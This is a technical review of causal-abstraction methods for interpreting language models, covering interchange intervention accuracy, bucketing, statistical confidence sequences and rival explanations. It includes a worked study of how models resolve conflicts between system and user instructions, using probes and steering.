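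A causal model can score perfectly and still reveal little about how a network computes its answer. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to add three numbers. A causal model whose only intermediate variable is the finished total scored perfectly at every layer. They call it the trivial model because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the total.

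A score of 70 percent could come from a mostly correct causal model or a completely misleading one, and the pattern of failures helps to tell which. For example, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.85 could mean that 15 percent of swaps fail at random. It could also mean that the causal model holds perfectly for 92 percent of the inputs and fails whenever either prompt in a swap comes from the other 8 percent, since 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.85.

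### Finding where a model fails

The simplest way to find a pattern is to group the swaps by some property of the base and source prompts, such as the wording of the instruction, and calculate the IIA for each combination. This works only if the researcher thinks of the right property.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) searches for a set of examples on which a causal model holds without exception. It treats 1,000 correctly answered examples from a language-inference task as points in a graph, and joins two points with an edge if swapping activations between them, in either direction, produces the output the causal model predicts. It then looks for the largest clique, a set in which every point has an edge to every other. An example is excluded if its swap with even one member of the set fails.

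Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relax this requirement and turn the search into a method with four steps:

1. Keep only the prompts that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Test every pair of prompts in both directions, build the graph, and search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the possible edges are present. This group is the target bucket. The search starts from each of the ten prompts with the most edges and keeps adding the prompt that leaves the group most densely connected.
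4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new prompt belongs to.

They first tried it on GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. Using DAS, they found a place before the end of the prompt where swapping the final answer gave an IIA of 0.78. In nearly all the prompts in the target bucket, *A* and *B* were not both true, so the answer was the same as *C*. The activation apparently carried *C* rather than the final answer.

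The observed IIA of 0.78 is close to what this explanation predicts. Each comparison was true half the time. If the swap transfers only *C*, the network and the high-level model both answer "true" whenever *C* is true in the source prompt. When *C* is false there, they agree only if "*A* and *B*" has the same value in both prompts, which happens 62.5 percent of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 0.81. An activation can score about 0.8 for a variable it does not carry.

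Li and colleagues then added "*A* and *B*" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and found *A* and *B* separately. They conclude that the network computes "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" rather than the equivalent "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)". Comparing the two formulas directly would also require searching for "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*" inside the network.

### Buckets in language models

Li and colleagues also applied the method to the finding that networks look up list items by position, but less reliably in the middle of the list. They tested all pairs among 512 prompts, using ten-item lists with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, and found only 24 percent of the possible edges. The target bucket contained mainly questions about the first three items and the last one. We calculate that the largest clique in a random graph with equally few edges would have seven or eight prompts, so a much larger bucket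 is unlikely to be an artifact of the search.

When a classifier used only the item's position to select new prompts, IIA on those prompts was 90 percent. IIA was 98 percent when a classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, so position alone does not fully explain where the causal model holds.

In a third test, bucketing gave a misleading result. Li and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B for a subspace that carries the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country. The IIA on new prompts was only 14.3 percent, but bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would also pass these tests and produce one bucket for each language. We therefore disagree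 with Li and colleagues' description of the subspace as highly faithful for these languages.

The same problem affects the second bucket in the logic task, where *A* and *B* are both true. Every correct answer there is "true", so a swap that has no effect still counts as a success. Success on a bucket is evidence for a causal model only if the bucket contains many pairs on which the answer should change.

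Testing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since 512 prompts give 261,632 swaps. Researchers have so far used the method mostly on hypotheses with a single variable, and Li and colleagues expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Different causal models for different inputs

If different causal models hold for different inputs, Pîslar and colleagues combine them by dividing the inputs into groups and giving each group its own model. In their example, the network adds *X* and *Y* first if *X* is at most 3, adds *Y* and *Z* first if *X* is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if *X* is larger.

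Their addition experiment shows why this might help. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, but by layer 11 they could swap only the total. In the layers between, the variable "*X* + *Y*" did better than the other two-number sums, probably because the network can attend to *X* when it processes *Y* but cannot yet attend to *Z*. No model except the trivial one was fully accurate in those layers. The network seemed to move from one stage to the next at different layers for different inputs.

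Pîslar and colleagues measure a combined model in two ways. Its faithfulness is its IIA, and its strength is the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model:

$$\text{Strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

The researcher chooses a minimum IIA. For each causal model, a search then collects as many inputs as it can while keeping their average IIA at or above that minimum. The search keeps the largest of these groups, removes its inputs and repeats the process on the rest.

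On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single causal models covered at most about half of the inputs when the required IIA was 100 percent. Two combinations of models covered 75 and 88 percent. When the required IIA was lowered to 80 percent, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them no longer helped. On the addition task, which had 1,000 inputs, combining models also helped mainly when the required IIA was 90 percent or more.

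These gains come partly from the search's extra freedom to choose between two models for each input. The search also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. Its result is a list of inputs, so to predict anything about a new prompt, the researcher needs a rule for assigning it to a group, based on something like the size of *X*, and has to test that rule on prompts the search did not use.

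### Testing while looking at the results

All these scores come from a sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the quantity being estimated. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a hidden layer of an image classifier and treated the smaller network as the high-level model. The two networks agreed on 99.0 percent of tests when each remaining unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent.

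If a researcher fixes the number of independent tests *n* in advance, a standard formula gives an interval around the score:

$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the observed score and *δ* is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 swaps and *δ* = 0.05, an IIA of 0.85 gives an interval of about 0.81 to 0.89.

This guarantee does not hold if a researcher checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. For an ordinary 95 percent interval based on the normal distribution, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one miss to about 19 percent. Choosing new tests based on earlier results causes a different error. If a researcher sees failures on long prompts and then tests more long prompts, the plain average no longer describes the original mix of prompts.

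Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, all contain the true value, however many times the researcher looks. One way to build it divides the accepted error among all possible looks:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n = \delta$$

Using $\delta_n$ in place of $\delta$ in the first formula gives an interval of 0.85 ± 0.095 after 1,000 swaps, a little over twice as wide as before.

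A second method usually gives much narrower intervals. A hypothetical gambler bets against each candidate value for the true score, with stakes that depend only on earlier results. If the candidate is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5 percent. The 95 percent interval contains every candidate against which the money has not grown that much. For the image classifier with the 99.0 percent score, this method needed 64 tests to establish a score of at least 0.90, while the first method needed 1,141. In 500 simulated evaluations with a check after every ten tests, the 95 percent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 percent of the time.

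Researchers can also test suspected failures more often, provided they reweight the results. They sample from a mix of the original distribution and one that favours suspected failures, then weight each test by its original probability divided by its new one. A swap that is twice as likely to be tested as under the original distribution counts half as much. In small trials with five runs per method, Asiaee found that this did not reduce the median number of tests needed. Showing that a poor score was below 0.70 took 118 tests when the sampler adapted to earlier failures and 88 with random sampling. Showing that a good score was above 0.90 took 3,800 tests with the adaptive sampler and 1,217 with random sampling.

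To compare two rival causal models, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same swaps and estimating the difference between their scores. If a researcher scans many layers and reports the best one, each confidence interval also needs a stricter error level. For 32 layers, the simplest correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/32.

The guarantee assumes that the prompts are independent draws, so the 261,632 swaps among 512 prompts do not count as 261,632 independent tests. It also requires the researcher to fix the causal model and the alignment map before drawing the test pairs. Asiaee acknowledges that a precise estimate of the score does not show that the causal model describes the right mechanism.

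### Many explanations of one small network

If two causal models both pass every test, more testing cannot decide between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true, checks whether only the second is true, and accepts either case.

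The researchers first searched for circuits by removing every part of the network outside a candidate circuit and checking whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. 85 circuits did. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, consistent with the neuron's activations, and found an average of 535.8 valid assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of one network in total.

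They also worked in the reverse order, starting with two algorithms for XOR and then searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate variables. Both algorithms had alignments with perfect IIA, 159 in total. Unlike the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps, this result does not depend on complex nonlinear functions of the activations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had only one valid way to place an algorithm, and none had only one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

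It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so very few tests can separate the candidates, whereas an instruction can apply to thousands of words, which allows many more tests. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

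The counts also overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. If two parts of a network can each produce the answer, both are valid circuits, and the accurate description includes both. Two algorithms with different intermediate variables conflict more seriously, because they imply different computations on the way to the answer. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle such conflicts, since an explanation with one extra part is not obviously worse.

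### When different coordinates mean the same thing

Two researchers may appear to disagree only because they use different coordinates. For example, they might describe the same operation using different sets of ten learned directions in the same subspace. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes of coordinates are always harmless in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*

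They divide the coordinates of a representation into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and consider interventions that set whole blocks. Their theorem covers every invertible change of representation. Such a change preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if it transforms the coordinates within each block separately and then, at most, reorders the coordinates. The researcher has to keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of these abstractions.

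A change of coordinates can cause problems when it mixes blocks. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be binary variables, each in its own block, and define new coordinates $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where ⊕ is XOR. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ instead of setting $y_1$ to a constant, and recovering $x_1$ requires both new coordinates.

Some abstractions still hold after mixing. Suppose a high-level variable is $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and mixing XORs $x_3$, from another block, into both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two copies of $x_3$ cancel, so the high-level variable stays the same. Mixing removes the general guarantee, so the researcher has to check the specific abstraction.

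Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress and rebuild synthetic data. They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept the four that rebuilt the data accurately. They then changed one variable in the reference network and translated the edit into those four. The outputs were close to the intended ones, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference network. The data had a known structure that matched the networks' design, so the result illustrates the idea but isn't evidence about language models. Still, the theorem suggests a way to compare two DAS results. If each researcher's subspace for the operation can be computed from the other's alone, they have probably found the same variable.

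### A correct abstraction on too few inputs

A causal model can also pass because two possible causes always vary together in the inputs. For example, a system might have two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The system ignores $X_2$, copies $X_1$ into an intermediate variable $X_3$, and copies $X_3$ into the output.

A high-level model might have $Y_1$ determine $Y_2$ and $Y_2$ determine the output, with $Y_1$ standing for $X_2$ and $Y_2$ for $X_3$. Both models give the same output in both cases. They also agree after any intervention on the intermediate variable, since setting either $X_3$ or $Y_2$ to 1 produces an output of 1. But the high-level model has the wrong cause, so on the new input (1, 0) it predicts 0, while the system gives 1.

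Every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any finite set of tested inputs, someone can construct a second system that behaves identically on all of them and differently on one more, so no test guarantees a correct prediction outside the tested range. This only partly answers the puzzle, which also concerns how to explain the original cases. The system never used $X_2$, even when the two inputs were equal.

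Another response is to allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, as long as they state the condition, here $X_1 = X_2$. Networks learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs, so forbidding such explanations would rule out useful ones. The condition makes the predictions correct, but the explanation still has $X_2$ in place of the real cause.

We think researchers can often solve this problem by intervening on the input variables separately. Setting $X_2 = 1$ in a run on (0, 0) leaves the system's output at 0, while the high-level model predicts 1. The puzzle arises because its test allows interventions only on the intermediate variable. If every prompt in an experiment pairs a French instruction with French user input, a researcher can still swap the early activations at the user's words alone. The swap creates a combination that the prompts never contained, so it is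 best to confirm the result with real prompts whose instruction and user input are in different languages.

Bucketing deliberately restricts the range of inputs. In the logic task, the claim that "this activation carries the final answer" looks correct on the target bucket because the final answer equals *C* there. Anyone who reports a high IIA within a bucket therefore has to state the condition that defines the bucket.

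### Choosing one model or reporting several

Suppose two causal models score 0.91 and 0.88 on the same 2,000 independently drawn swaps. Their predictions differ on 200 of these swaps, and the network's output matches the first model's prediction on 130 and the second's on 70. This is strong evidence that the first model predicts better on this mix of swaps. It is much weaker evidence that the second model is wrong everywhere, because the output matched its prediction in more than a third of the cases where the two differed.

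The researcher should next look for something the 70 swaps have in common. If they mostly involve long inputs, the researcher can propose that the network uses one mechanism for short inputs and another for long ones, and test this on new prompts. If the new prompts support the proposal, the researcher should report a combined model. If the 70 swaps have nothing in common, the first model is the better approximation, but the researcher should report how often it fails.

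Choosing one causal model over its rivals is justified when it scores higher on swaps where their predictions differ, and still does so on new words and phrasings, with the same kind of alignment map. The difference in scores must also hold up after correcting for the number of models and locations tried. A higher overall IIA is not enough, because a causal model can score higher by making weaker claims, as the trivial model does.

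When two models predict the same result for every feasible swap, the researcher should report both. For some purposes, the choice between them doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it predicts the network's behaviour and shows how to control it, even when other explanations exist. A developer who wants to know whether changing an instruction will change the answer can rely on any model that predicts this correctly for the relevant inputs. A researcher who claims that the network computes a particular intermediate step needs more evidence, because a rival model without that step may fit equally well.

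## A worked case: system instructions against user instructions

A system instruction might ask for answers that begin with "Hello" while the user asks for one that begins with "Greetings". Developers generally expect the system instruction to take precedence because it has the system role. But in an ordinary chat prompt, the system instruction also comes first and is often worded like a policy, so we can't tell from the outcome of one conflict whether the role was the reason.

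### Two rival models

The role model has a variable for each instruction's role and a variable for the winner, and the instruction with the system role wins. The position-and-wording model has no arrow from role to winner. Instead, the winner depends on the instructions' order, their wording, and whether they share a message. A network fits the position-and-wording model if it writes plain text rather than JSON (a data format) regardless of which role the request for plain text has.

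The table uses a simple version of that model, in which the earlier instruction always wins.

| Prompt | Role model | Earlier instruction wins |
|---|---|---|
| System: "Hello", then user: "Greetings" | Hello | Hello |
| User: "Greetings", then system: "Hello" | Hello | Greetings |
| User: "Hello", then user: "Greetings" | No prediction | Hello |

The prompt in the second row can distinguish between the models, unlike the ordinary chat prompt in the first row, but some chat templates reject a system message that isn't first. In a weaker form of the role model, the role only raises the chance that an instruction is followed. To test this form, a researcher has to change the role and keep everything else the same.

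### Forty-one conflicts in four conditions

For *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints on form, style and content, such as writing in the past tense and writing in the present tense. They tested eight open-weight models in four conditions. A program checked each answer, so no language model had to judge it.

| Condition | System message | User message |
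|---|---|---|
| A | One constraint | The task |
| B | None | One constraint and the task |
| C | One constraint | The opposing constraint and the task |
| D | None | Both constraints and the task |

They ran every conflict in both directions, with 50 tasks. In condition C, they also combined five wordings of the system instruction with five wordings of the user instruction, which brought the total to 114,800 prompts per model.

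In conditions A and B, every model followed the constraint at least 94 percent of the time, so the constraints were not too hard. In condition C, the share of answers that followed the system instruction ranged from 10 to 96 percent.

These shares don't yet measure the effect of the system message. Suppose a model follows the system instruction in 60 percent of conflicts. If it also follows the first of two instructions in a single user message 60 percent of the time, the system message added nothing. If it follows the first instruction only 30 percent of the time there, the system message added 30 points. Condition D supplies this comparison, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues define the system-channel effect as

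$$\text{Effect} = \text{share following the system in C} - \text{share following the first instruction in D}$$

using the plainest wording in both conditions. The effect was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 for Gemma-4-E4B. It was close to zero for Gemma-3-27B (+0.02) and Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03), and negative for Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26) and Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29).

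Gemma-3-27B's result is not evidence for or against the role model, because its chat template has no system role and puts the system text into the user's turn. Conditions C and D therefore give the network almost the same tokens, and both rival models predict an effect near zero. A causal graph for Gemma can include a "system role" variable, but nothing in the prompt corresponds to it apart from the text and its position.

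Wording also mattered, but its effect varied by model. A system instruction with a claim of absolute authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 0.27 over the plain wording but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. On both Llama models, the most forceful of the five user wordings reduced system compliance to 0.02 or less.

### What the same-channel control leaves mixed

Going from condition D to condition C changes the first instruction's role, but it also puts the two instructions in separate messages. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models and found that this separation alone affects which instruction a model follows. They sent two conflicting lines, both in the user role, in either one message or two. Among replies that followed one of the lines, 72 to 95 percent followed the first when both were in one message, compared with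 23 to 63 percent when they were in two. The share fell in every model, by 20 to 61 percentage points.

The negative effects that Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured could therefore come entirely from the message boundary rather than the system role. We can't be sure, because Laddha and colleagues did not test the same Llama and Qwen models. They did test gpt-oss-20b, whose first line fell from 76 to 53 percent when they split the message. If the split had a similar effect in the other benchmark, the role itself adds more than the measured 20 points for this model.

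Laddha and colleagues also compared putting the same labelled policy in the real system message with putting it in a user message. In both cases the policy came first and the conflicting line came in a later message. For gpt-oss, they used the developer message as the system message. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, every model in every setting followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. This comparison has its own confounder, because the chat formats put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, next to the policy. The drop did not appear in tasks about output format, which offered no tools. In those tasks, both gpt-oss models followed the policy more often when it was in the developer message, by 11 to 14 points.

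Qwen 3 followed a policy sent first in the system message in only 6 to 17 percent of its conflicts with later lines, and sending the policy last raised that by 20 to 48 percentage points. A causal model in which role decides the conflict clearly fails there. On gpt-oss, a causal model that ignores role fails, because gpt-oss followed a developer message sent last about 88 percent of the time, against 54 to 63 percent for the same labelled text in a user message. Sending the developer message last rather than first also raised the rate by 12 to 20 points, so a correct rule for gpt-oss needs both role and position.

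These percentages leave out replies that followed neither line. When Laddha and colleagues counted all usable replies, the rate at which gpt-oss-20b followed a developer message sent first fell from 63 to 35 percent, partly because the model often took no action.

### Shortcuts in role learning

Developers can train a network to respect roles, but the network may learn something else that gives the same answers on the training prompts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it. In each of about 2,300 training examples, the system message stated a task and the user message was ambiguous. For example, the system message might ask the model to classify a question as asking for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response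 is "Hypothetical", because the model should classify the user's question rather than answer it.

Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A network that used the messages' roles should have responded differently, but the responses stayed largely the same. The network had apparently learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appear. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem.

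The retrained network had a different shortcut. It followed the system's task when the task came right at the start of the prompt, but much less reliably when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. Extra sentences also change the prompt's meaning, so Wang and colleagues tested the effect of position alone. A transformer receives a number for each token's position, and they raised these numbers for the system's task while leaving the text, order and role markers unchanged. As the numbers rose, the network gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction.

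This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network relied on position rather than role. The evidence comes from only two models, though, and a network trained on far more varied conflicts might learn the role itself. Wang and colleagues also tried training the representations of the role markers, but this helped little. Training with a gap between the position numbers of system and user tokens worked better, which suggests that the ordinary markers are a weak signal.

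### Reading the outcome from activations

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10 percent of conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues asked whether its activations nevertheless reveal which side will win. They trained probes at the last prompt token, on a sample with equal numbers of system and user wins, using three methods:

- **Difference in means.** The direction is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the average activation before system wins minus the average before user wins. Its best accuracy was 0.81.
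- **Covariance-corrected difference.** The direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among prompts with the same outcome. This gives less weight to noisy directions. Its best accuracy was 0.97.
- **Logistic regression.** This fits the direction directly to the outcomes. Its best accuracy was 0.92.

A classifier given only surface features (the conflict, the two wordings, and which constraint was in the system message) reached 0.80. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the activations contain 17 points' worth of information beyond these features.

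We think this comparison overstates the probe's advantage over the baseline. Suppose the network always follows a request for plain text over one for JSON, and a request for numbered lists over one for bullets. Whether it follows the system instruction then depends on which constraint is assigned to that instruction, and the effect of the assignment differs between conflicts. To predict this, a classifier needs a separate weight for every combination of conflict and assignment, but the baseline has only one weight for each conflict and a single assignment weight shared by all 41 conflicts. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the network's tendency to follow some constraints over others, as in the position-and-wording model.

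Results from Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b suggest the same conclusion. Probes trained and tested at the last token of the system message also scored well in these networks. That token comes before the user's message, so the probes must be predicting the outcome from the system instruction alone. The best scores for the two networks, 0.95 and 0.93, came from positions in the generated answer, where the network has already started or finished following one of the instructions.

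If one "priority" variable settled every conflict the same way, a probe trained on one category of constraint should work on another. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged 0.68 within a category and 0.50 (chance) across categories. For gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56.

The three methods also found nearly unrelated directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its average absolute value across layers was 0.02 between the two difference methods, 0.07 between the plain difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the other difference method and logistic regression. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions average about 0.01.

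### Why the best reader steers badly

A direction in activation space can predict the outcome very well and still be a poor way to change it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first averages 3 when the model will follow the system instruction and −3 when it will follow the user's, with a typical spread of 1, and later layers use its sign to choose between them. The second averages 1 and −1 in the same two cases, with a typical spread of 0.1. It predicts the outcome very well, but changing it has no effect because no later layer uses it.

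Both numbers predict the winner, but the second is less noisy for its size. The covariance-corrected method divides each difference in means by the squared spread:

$$\left(\frac{6}{1^2},\ \frac{2}{0.1^2}\right) = (6,\ 200)$$

This direction lies almost entirely along the unused number. Raising the first number from −3 to 0 would require moving about 100 units along it, which would push the second number to around 100 when it normally stays near 1 or −1. In a real network, a change like that can easily disrupt other computations. Moving along the plain difference in means, (6, 2), would raise the first number by the same amount in about 3.2 units.

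Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream during generation. They used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". They tested both assignments of each conflict, which made eight cells of 96 answers. Steering sometimes produced only repetitive text, so they left out answers that a rule-based check classed as broken.

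| Direction added at layer 12 | Share following the system |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Logistic regression on one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four single-conflict directions, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four single-conflict directions, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Covariance-corrected difference | 0.156 |

The covariance-corrected direction separated the outcomes best on these four conflicts, but adding it barely raised compliance and caused refusals and repetition. The steering experiments did not include the plain difference in means. It was the weakest probe, but our example suggests it would be worth trying.

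The score rises fourfold to 0.530, but it excludes damaged answers. We calculate from the single-cell results that a plain average of the eight cells would be at least 0.59. The reported figure is lower, so the check apparently removed more answers from the cells where steering worked well than from those where it didn't.

### Two cells near zero

At the best strength, compliance exceeded 0.65 in six of the eight cells. It stayed near zero in the other two, where the system asked for JSON and the user for plain text, and where the system asked for past tense and the user for present tense. With these assignments reversed, compliance was 0.85 and 0.95.

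A single priority variable would not behave like this, because setting it to "system" should make the system instruction win whichever constraint it contains. For these two conflicts, a simpler explanation is that the vector pushed the network towards plain text and away from past tense, regardless of which instruction came from the system. In one steered answer that supports this explanation, the system instruction required present tense, but the network used future tense. The checking program counted this as a success because it mainly checked for past-tense verbs.

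The other two conflicts are harder to explain this way. The same vector made the model follow the system's choice of list style and greeting in both assignments, so it must have carried more than a preference for one format. But the system instruction always came first, so the vector might represent "follow the first instruction" rather than "follow the system". The average direction could also combine several mechanisms, one for each kind of conflict. A researcher who proposes a single priority variable has to explain the two failures, for example by finding another direction that works in all eight cells.

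An earlier study of the same model, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), had a similar problem. It compared system–user conflicts with conflicts inside one user message that had social cues, such as a chief executive against an intern or a majority against a minority. Probes predicted the outcome well in all cases, but the probe direction for system–user conflicts was almost perpendicular to those for the social ones. Zeng also measured how much each instruction's tokens directly contributed to the score of the first answer token. The system's tokens contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5 percent of prompts, while the majority's tokens contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71 percent.

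Zeng then tried to strengthen system instructions with a vector pointing from the average system–user activation to the average majority–minority one. In one test, the system instruction was to use the word "like" at least 10 times, and the user instruction was to use it fewer than 2 times. The steered answer used it 20 times. When the instructions were swapped, the steered answer used it 339 times, although the system instruction now called for fewer than 2. In another test, the vector shortened answers whether the instruction to be brief came from the system or the user, and a random vector of the same size sometimes did too. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role, but the examples fit equally well with a vector that favours short or repetitive text. Without the swapped prompts, the first result would have looked like evidence that the vector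 strengthened system instructions specifically.

### Conflicting cues in code

A comment that contradicts a program's code creates a similar conflict with a clear right answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In one version, the code agreed with the cues in its comments and names. The other two changed either the code or a cue, for example by replacing "even" with "odd", without changing the number of tokens. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted each function's output. Accuracy fell by 39.7 points on average when code and cue conflicted, and many wrong answers were the ones the cue suggested.

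They then patched the residual stream between matching and conflicting versions, in both directions, and measured recovery. Recovery is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the preference between the two candidate answers all the way to its value in the source version. The median best recovery was 1.01 at the changed tokens, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last position, around layers 23 to 26. As with other patching grids, only the results between these two extremes are informative. In the median run, one other token reached a recovery of at least 0.3. These tokens had a median best recovery of 0.52, typically around layers 10 and 11.

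Information about the conflict passed through a few tokens in the middle of the prompt. The study doesn't test anything equivalent to the system role, because each patch transfers a change in the text. Studying role in the same way would require prompts with different role markers but instructions in the same order.

### The interchange test still to be run

We know of no study that has swapped an internal role variable between prompts and compared the answer with the predictions of both rival causal models. Two recent interventions come close. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) took activations from runs without a system prompt and inserted them into runs with one, using ten coding questions per model. This tests whether certain layers carry the effect of having a system prompt, but it doesn't isolate what the system role contributes.

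Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changed how strongly each instruction influences later tokens. In the sum $o$ that an attention head computes with weights $\alpha_t$, they multiplied each position's vector $v_t$ by a factor $m_t$:

$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, v_t$$

In the heads where the user's instruction contributed more to the first answer token, the factor was above 1 for the system instruction and below 1 for the user's. On one set of simple prompts, these factors raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system instruction from 6.6 to 85.6 percent. The network can therefore carry out the system instruction when that instruction's influence is strong enough. But the researchers choose which tokens to strengthen, so the method can succeed even if the network doesn't represent roles. They also used it to favour the lower-ranked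 side in conflicts with social cues, which lowered compliance with the higher-ranked side from 42.1 to 14.9 percent.

The missing test would adapt the patching that Pola and Balasubramanian applied to keywords, using role as the variable instead. gpt-oss-20b is a good first subject because its behaviour depends on role and its template accepts a developer message after a user message. The base prompt has a developer message asking for "Hello", followed by a user message asking for "Greetings". The source prompt has a user message asking for "Welcome", followed by a developer message asking for "Thanks". The researcher finds a subspace for role, then replaces the base prompt's values in that subspace with the source prompt's, at both instructions and their role markers. We assume the unpatched network answers the base prompt with "Hello".

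| Hypothesis | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Role decides | Greetings |
| Position and wording decide | Hello |
| The swap also transfers the source's text | Welcome or Thanks |

An answer beginning with "Greetings" would still be ambiguous, because the activation at the second instruction might already encode that the second instruction takes priority. The researcher should also swap the role at the first instruction alone, where the network has not yet processed the second. The role model predicts fewer answers beginning with "Hello", and the position-and-wording model predicts no change.

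On Llama-3.1-8B, which usually follows the user, the unpatched answer would be "Greetings". A causal model based on role, in which the user outranks the system, predicts that the full swap will change the answer to "Hello". If Llama instead follows the later message because of its position, the answer should stay "Greetings".

The behavioural results for gpt-oss suggest that the answer will change on some prompts and not on others. To judge the size of the change, the researcher can compare it with results on the prompt that the swap imitates, which has "Hello" in a user message and "Greetings" in a later developer message. If the swap isolates the role, the model should answer "Greetings" about as often after the swap as on that prompt.

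## What goes wrong when the causal model is wrong

Developers can use a causal model of how a language model uses instructions to decide which lines of a system prompt to delete, which weights to edit, which activations to steer and when to trust a monitor. Each decision relies on a different part of the causal model, so an error that doesn't affect one decision can still make another one wrong.

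### Used on a different mix of prompts

Suppose a causal model has the rule "the answer follows the system instruction". In this invented example, the rule predicts the network's answer on every ordinary prompt, where the user's request is compatible with the instruction, and on no prompt where the two conflict. If *c* is the share of conflicts, the accuracy of the rule is

$$\text{Accuracy} = (1-c)\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + c\,a_{\text{conflict}}$$

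where the two *a* terms are its accuracy on each kind of prompt, here 1 and 0. A test with 10 percent conflicts gives 90 percent. A developer sees this score and decides that the product's answers need no further checks. But 60 percent of the prompts in the product contain conflicts, so the rule is right only 40 percent of the time. A larger test would not have helped. With 10,000 prompts in the original mix, the score would still be about 90 percent, with a narrower confidence interval around it.

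The test can also favour the wrong model. Suppose a rival rule is right on 80 percent of prompts of either kind.

| Share of conflicts | "System wins" rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
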